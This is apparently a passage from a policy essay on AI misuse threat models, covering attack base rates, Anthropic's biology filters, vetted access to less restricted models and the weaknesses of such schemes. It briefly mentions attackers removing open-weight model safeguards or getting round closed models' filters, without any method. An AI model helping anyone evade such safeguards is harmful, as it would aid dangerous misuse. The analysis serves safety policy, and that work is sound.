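Past attack rates are a poor substitute for the separate factors. Suppose a group of 20,000 people has made one serious attempt every 50 years. This could mean that one person in a million acquired the motive each year and always followed through, or that one in 10,000 did so and 99% of them gave up. A tool that made it easy to finish would have no effect in the first case and could make attempts a hundred times as common in the second. Because of the selection effect, the record may also omit many people who tried and failed.

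Copycat attacks or skilled people losing their careers could also raise the rate without any change in technology. Even in cybercrime, where data are far better, Murray and colleagues warn that figures more than a year old may be out of date.

A threat model should therefore give a range. If p, f and q could each be ten times too high or too low, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction. A government cannot use such a range to predict the number of attacks, but it can use it to see which unknown matters most and whether a safeguard is worthwhile even at the low end.

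The formula also suggests where safeguards would help most. Amodei explains that Anthropic's biology filters are meant to stop detailed guidance over weeks or months, and that they have not failed if one isolated fact gets through. This aim makes sense if novices mostly fail because they cannot correct their mistakes or keep going. The filters would do less to stop an expert, who may need only an occasional answer.

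### Vetted access

If having a career keeps people with dangerous skills from misusing them, a developer could try to preserve that protection by offering its most capable models only to people with careers. Under vetted access, users get a model with fewer restrictions after showing who they are, where they work and why they need it. Everyone else gets a version that refuses dangerous requests. Anthropic's trials with unrestricted Claude models were a narrow form of vetted access.

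Under vetted access, users have institutional standing to lose, a stake that a self-taught or unemployed user may lack. A scientist who misuses the model could lose a job and a reputation, and the developer knows whom to report. In the choice rule, vetted access selects people with a high K and raises c, the chance of capture. It also keeps some of the benefits of AI for medicine and security research that a complete ban would eliminate.

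Suppose only the 20,000 experts in the earlier three-group table got the unrestricted model, and it raised their chance of success from 50% to 75%. Their expected successes would rise from 0.0001 to 0.00015. If the restricted version gave everyone else no useful help and they had no other way to gain the ability, total expected successes would be 97% lower than the 0.005 in the table. Real safeguards would not work that well, but the example shows why giving experts more help can be safer than giving everyone the same amount.

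Vetted access relies on the filter, so it shares the filter's weaknesses. If Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters, he was the kind of established scientist such a scheme would have approved. The Americans who attacked companies while working in the security industry would also have looked respectable. A check when someone applies cannot show that their career will collapse a year later, so developers would have to renew approvals and monitor use. An approved user could also share an account or have it stolen.

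The scheme would exclude many honest people. In the table, two of the 2 million trained people without careers have the motive, so excluding the whole group would turn away 999,999 harmless people for each dangerous one. Those turned away would include students, independent researchers and scientists at small or little-known institutions, often in poorer countries. Some would need the model to do the work that could win them a job. Excluding them could leave them with less to lose, which would worsen the problem the scheme is supposed to solve. Developers could accept other evidence of trustworthiness, such as a sponsor or a record of responsible research, but the more kinds of evidence they accepted, the more people they would have to check.

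Competition could weaken the safeguards that unvetted users are supposed to face. Amodei reports that biology filters make up close to 5% of the running cost of some Anthropic models, and he worries that rivals could save money by leaving them out. Someone rejected by one company could then go to another.

Open-weight models are a harder problem because their developers publish the files needed to run them, so anyone with suitable computers can use them without an account and try to remove the safeguards. Murray and colleagues assume in their models that attackers have full use of AI's dangerous capabilities, because they have either modified an open-weight model or got round a closed model's safeguards. Vetted access offers no protection if that is true. If open-weight models reach the level of closed models a year later, it offers a year in which to improve other defences.
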